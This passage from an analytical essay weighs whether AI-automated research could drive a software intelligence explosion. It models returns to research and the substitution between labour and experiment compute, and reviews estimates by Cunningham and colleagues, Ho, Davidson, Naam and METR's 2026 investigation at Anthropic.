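where A is software efficiency and S is all the research done so far. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI researchers are also working twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the previous one. This ratio is exactly 1 when r is 1, which is why 1 is the threshold.

| Returns to research (r) | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, if the first takes six months |
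|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months |
| 1 | 2× | 6, 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4× | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months |

With r at 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so it must stop being realistic at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points to the time needed to go once around the loop as a limit. Growth can't become infinite unless that time falls rapidly towards zero, and a laboratory that needs weeks to train each new AI system can't go around the loop in hours.

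Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly the threshold for an explosion. With the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1 if software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, which Anson Ho considers most likely, and 0.11 if it had grown 13% a year, as Whitfill's correction for selection bias implies. Whether the simple model predicts an explosion therefore depends on which estimate of past software progress is used.

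Fast recent software progress doesn't prove that r is high, because research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI models used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Replacing experiments with labour

Doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the amount of research, contrary to the simple model, because researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to run their tests.

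How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. A standard formula, with equal weight on each input, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is research output, L is labour and E is experiment compute, and all three start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E). With E fixed at 1, extra labour has these effects:

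| Increase in research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000× | 2.0× | 100× | 2,550× |
| Unlimited | 2× | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, one after the other. Unlimited labour can cut the thinking time to nothing, but the experiments take as long as before, so the project finishes at most twice as fast. With an elasticity of 2, researchers can get much further by reasoning more carefully and choosing better experiments.

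The same formula gives the value of extra chips before and after automation:

| Elasticity | Gain from doubling experiment compute today | Gain after labour has risen 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 8% |

Automation therefore makes experiment compute more valuable if the elasticity is below 1 and less valuable if it is above 1. Total compute stays valuable in either case, because automated researchers also run on chips. A company that doubled all its chips could double both its experiments and its automated researchers, which would double research output at any of these elasticities.

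The threshold for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is 1, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41%, so r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If σ is 0.5, output soon reaches its ceiling, and no value of r could keep the loop accelerating. If σ is 2, the required r starts at 2 but falls to 1.1 once labour has risen 100-fold. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because more efficient training methods also reduce the compute that some experiments need.

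### What laboratories' behaviour suggests

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how leading laboratories divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed. They fitted two versions of the formula. Labour and compute were substitutes (elasticity above 1) in the version with raw compute, but complements (elasticity below 1) in the version that measured compute relative to the size of frontier models.

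The versions can disagree because they imply opposite changes in price. A company spends a growing share of its budget on the input that is getting cheaper if the two inputs are substitutes, and on the one that is getting more expensive if they are complements. The price of compute has fallen, so a growing share of spending on compute looks like substitution. But if that price halves while frontier training runs become four times as large, a trial run at a hundredth of the frontier scale costs twice as much, and the same growing share looks like a sign of complements.

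So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. They suggest that laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

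Laboratories' budgets are another source of evidence. If a company divides its money well, 1% more of an input that takes up 40% of its spending would raise output by 0.4%. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7 billion on everything except serving customers, and 41% of that went to staff and other costs besides research compute. By this reasoning, 1% more research labour would have raised output by about 0.4% at most. That suggests compute was slightly more important than labour at the time, but it is weak evidence about a world with 100 times the labour. All three elasticities in the tables are consistent with a budget split equally between the two inputs today.

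Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. If output is a product of powers of compute and labour, with exponents that sum to one, that guess implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labour. A hundredfold increase in labour would then only quadruple the team's speed. This was one researcher's offhand guess, but that researcher works with the constraint.

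All these calculations treat AI systems as full replacements for human researchers. Whitfill stated this assumption in a forum comment about his own analysis. If some research tasks still needed a person, those tasks would hold back progress however many AI systems did the rest.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to test this in September 2026 without first settling the elasticity. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

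return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on the product of three quantities: how much research productivity rises with AI capability, the return to research (r), and how much capability rises with compute. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one, even with no growth in staff or chips. One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It puts r at 1 and estimates the third quantity at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between compute and the index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one more point on the index raised research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

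The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

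Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At 1.4, the loop would have only about a seventh of the required strength. But the result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If software improves tenfold a year and inputs still triple, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The 9% estimate would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

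The calculation therefore can't show that the loop is too weak, but it shows what laboratories would need to measure. The research gain from each extra point is probably also rising. As Cunningham and colleagues note, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process need almost no compute, the total would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up until the process that AI systems can't improve holds it back.

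METR found a similar pattern in a small experiment. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. This suggests that running today's agents for longer is a poor substitute for better researchers, although the curve for agents came from a single run and newer models may do better.

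### The dispute over scale-dependent methods

Part of the measured growth in software efficiency came from using existing methods in larger training runs, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would lack that source of growth. In Epoch AI's review, Ho therefore concludes that the usual estimates overstate the returns to research. But Ho also thinks they assume too slow a rate of software progress, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

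He is unsure which error is larger but leans against an explosion. He argues that methods that bring huge gains without more training compute are probably hard to find, or researchers would have found them already. He still sees about a 15% chance of extremely fast progress, such as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. He also thinks automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by improving models mainly through better practice environments.

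In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees with the objection in principle but argues that its effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare their newest algorithms with those from a few months or a year earlier, so training compute has had little time to grow and inflate the gain.

In his made-up example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model, which uses better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the new algorithms, using only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, the correction would lower r by about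 a quarter.

The correction is small because any method already in use in 2025 is part of both recipes, so its growing benefits largely cancel out. Davidson's argument is sound for a company that measures progress this way. However, the published estimates that Cunningham and others use come from regressions on models released over a decade, during which compute grew enormously. These estimates could be much more biased. Only the companies have the data to show how much, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

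His correction also concerns only how to measure past progress, not how many experiments automated researchers would need to find the next method. A company could accurately estimate r to be well above 1 and still lack the chips to test its AI systems' ideas.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until compute grows. They don't claim this is realistic, and they think a laboratory with fixed compute might well find algorithms that suit that amount of compute.

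### Naam's case from diminishing returns

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but without runaway acceleration. He cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues, though his range is more pessimistic than their central calculation. His range does fit their condition if AI makes researchers only about 1.4 times as productive.

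Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. Naam takes this as a sign that far more AI activity produces only a little more useful work.

Another explanation is that OpenAI had few spare chips for experiments. Its AI systems may have written plenty of code for tests that then had to wait for chips, or they may have made each experiment better without increasing the number. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI labour alone does not greatly increase the number of experiments, but they don't show whether the cause was poor ideas or a shortage of compute. If compute was the constraint, more chips would have made the AI systems more productive.

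Naam also doubts that huge numbers of AI systems working in parallel would solve much harder problems. In the tests he reviews, larger teams finished many separate tasks faster, but on hard problems each tenfold increase in team size brought the same small gain at best. Some forecasts assume much larger gains. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. A hundredfold increase in labour would then make it improve about 570 times as fast, compared with ten times under the equal-weight formula with an elasticity of 1.

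Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the simple model with r at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much new research as the last, but the loop still speeds up because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed.

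On the other side, Smith quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI systems have recently become good at. In 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI announced that they had solved it. Patel expects similar sustained effort to uncover many easy improvements in AI. But researchers usually have to run a new training method to test it, while mathematicians can check a proof without training anything. Success in mathematics shows what abundant labour can do without experiments, so it is weaker evidence about AI research, which relies on them.

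### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and progress doubled, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

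This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading laboratory. It doesn't show that the process could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock was growing rapidly. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics observed the company's spending on compute rising even faster than its models' capabilities. Ruling out faster growth in training compute also doesn't rule out a large role for the chips that run experiments and AI assistants.

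METR warned that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Infobae, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, a range that includes the uncertainty about such problems.

In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If a company's staff feel 12 times as productive but the company becomes only twice as fast, it may be short of something else, such as compute for experiments. In the equal-weight formula, 12 times the labour multiplies output by 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.5, by 3.5 if it is 1, and by 5 if it is 2.

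This match does not establish an elasticity of 0.5. If software and compute had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double, which implies an elasticity closer to 1. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 is hard to reconcile with the simple model, in which progress rises in proportion to labour.

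METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

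Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement, saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

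### Data and chips in an automated laboratory

Automated researchers might also run short of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that optimists expect AI research to be one of the easier fields to automate because computers can check code and the experts who could design practice tasks already work at the laboratories. AI systems could therefore become much better at AI research before they improve as much at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might affect the economy less than a rapid rise in benchmark scores would suggest.

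The stock of chips would not stay fixed for long either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops, slower than the one in software, in which AI systems could design better chips and help build and run the factories that make them. Forethought argues that these loops could drive an intelligence explosion even if better software alone could not. AI systems would then be improving compute as well as software, and the pace would depend partly on how quickly factories could be built.

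Money could have a similar effect sooner. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which improve the AI further. They note that this is already happening at individual companies. This cycle can also meet obstacles that algorithms can't remove, such as local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.
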